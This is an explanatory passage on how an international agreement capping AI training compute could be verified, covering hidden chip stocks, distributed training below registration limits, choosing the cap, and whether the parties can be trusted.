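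No single method has to find every cluster. For checks by other countries, Scher and colleagues rate sales records, mandatory reporting, black market monitoring and whistleblowers as very useful even for clusters of 16 chips. They see no role for satellites or power monitoring in finding clusters of 100 chips or fewer. These ratings are judgments, and Scher and colleagues concede that giving one party justified confidence that another has no secret project would be a significant challenge.

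The main objection is that several groups, each small enough to stay off the register, could train one model together. The draft forbids this, but inspectors who found one group might not be able to tell that it belonged to a larger project. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the original draft did not adequately address the problem, and adds a limit on memory. A group now has to register if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. The limit matters most for chips with a lot of memory for their speed. Sixteen 80-gigabyte A100s reach it, although together they are only about as fast as five H100s.

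In MIRI's simulations, the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and multiplies the number of sites it needs by five. Such a project would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, so MIRI considers it highly likely that someone would report it. Challenge inspections could also find evidence at one site that leads to the others.

That answer is good for frontier-scale training but weak for the draft's own cap. A one-year run at 10^24 FLOP would take seven or eight groups of 16 H100s, allowing for the efficiency lost by splitting the work. Even if the memory limit multiplied that number by five, a few people could look after the resulting 40 or so sites. The draft allows a lower registration limit, such as eight H100-equivalents, but Scher and colleagues expect even the limit of 16 to be hard to enforce.

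### Accepting a small hidden stock

The AI Futures Project expects some chips to stay hidden and tries to make them matter less. In one branch of its scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The lawful stock is 200 million, about half of which is used for AI research, so the covert project has about one two-hundredth of the computing power of lawful research. The group considers computing power a main driver of progress, so it expects the covert project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

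This is why Plan A lets the lawful stock keep growing but aims to slow the discovery of better algorithms. A covert team can copy a published algorithm but not a data center. The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project in its scenario would have less than a 10 percent chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough, and concludes that a government would not find the attempt worthwhile.

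A reader of the group's blog objected that China might sign the agreement to slow the United States, and would then lose little by also running a covert project, even one that would probably fail. Plan A partly answers this objection. Both countries raise the limit on AI capability together, so China's lawful companies slow down too, and China would risk losing the agreement if someone exposed the project. How much that risk would deter China depends on how much it values the agreement.

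Another criticism is that if the agreement collapsed, the parties could quickly turn the enormous stock of chips they had built by then to unrestricted research. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that presents Plan A, a contributor suggested restricting the supply of chips instead and letting algorithms improve, and thought this alone might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases. But the same number of hidden chips would then be a larger share of the total. Five hundred thousand chips are 0.25 percent of 200 million but 2.3 percent of the 22 million that existed at the end of 2025.

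The argument for tolerating hidden chips is also of little use for an agreement with a fixed compute cap. Five hundred thousand H100-equivalents would be a small part of the world's computing power, but in a year they could do about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, six times the highest cap in the existing proposals. Parties who tolerate hidden chips on this scale have to care mainly about who is ahead, and much less about whether anyone trains a model above a certain size. Scher and colleagues reject that position because they think a superintelligence would threaten everyone, whoever built it.

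### Raising the cap

The parties could also set the cap too high for chips missing from their inventory to reach. The largest run those chips could complete is the number of missing chips times the concealment period times the output per chip-year, and a verifier could not rule out a hidden run that breaks a cap below that. The table assumes a two-year run and a highly skilled team that gets 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP from each chip-year.

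| Missing H100-equivalents | Lowest cap the inventory could support (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 × 10^26 |
| 22,000 (0.1% of the end-2025 stock) | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| 330,000 (1.5% of the end-2025 stock) | 1.7 × 10^28 |
| 660,000 (Epoch AI's smuggling median) | 3.4 × 10^28 |
| 1 million (Koopmanschap and Barten's remainder) | 5.2 × 10^28 |

If inspectors could account for all but 0.1 percent of the 2025 stock of AI chips, they could almost enforce the cap of 10^27 FLOP in two of the existing proposals. If they missed as many chips as smugglers have moved to China, the cap would have to be about 70 times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest known run, and would restrict almost nobody today.

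Opponents of a higher cap point out that it could permit the models the agreement is meant to prevent. This danger would also grow as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, a run of 10^27 FLOP two years from now could produce a model that would take 9 × 10^27 FLOP today. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the parties would have to keep lowering the cap, while smaller violations became harder to detect.

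One argument for a higher cap is that a limit inspectors can check may restrain states more than a stricter one they can't. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban made a similar choice when they banned only the nuclear tests they could detect. Daley considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare and monitor large runs but not limit their size. Each would get some warning of what the other was doing, even if smaller runs went undetected. But if a state believes any run above 10^24 FLOP could be catastrophic, an agreement that reliably detects only much larger runs would do little to reassure it.

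### Relying on the parties' own caution

Some people debating Plan A doubt that either superpower would attempt a covert run. A government that accepts foreign inspectors in its data centers presumably does so because it fears what advanced AI could do. It would also know that discovery could end the agreement or lead to military strikes on the site.

Others reply that fear would affect the terms of the agreement more than it would affect the temptation to break it. Two governments that were very afraid of AI would agree on a low cap, but each could still gain by secretly training a somewhat better model than the other's. Defenders of the first view answer that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when they would gain by breaking them.

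States have broken weapons treaties they had joined. Iraq ran a covert enrichment program while it was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Soviet Union built up its biological weapons program after signing the convention that banned such weapons. Neither government necessarily shared the fear that led to the treaty. Daley adds that verification cannot create an interest in restraint where none exists. A state that expects a lead in AI to be lasting and decisive has little reason to accept monitoring, while two states that expect any lead to be temporary have more to gain from warning each other.

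An inspector who trusts the parties can lower the estimated chance that anyone would attempt a violation without changing the number of chips, which measures what a violator could do. Suppose that chance is 5 percent in a given year, the inventory would catch 90 percent of attempts, and an honest party triggers a false alarm 5 percent of the time. About half of all alarms would then be false. That share grows as the parties become more trustworthy, so the agreement would need a routine way to investigate a gap before anyone treats it as a violation.
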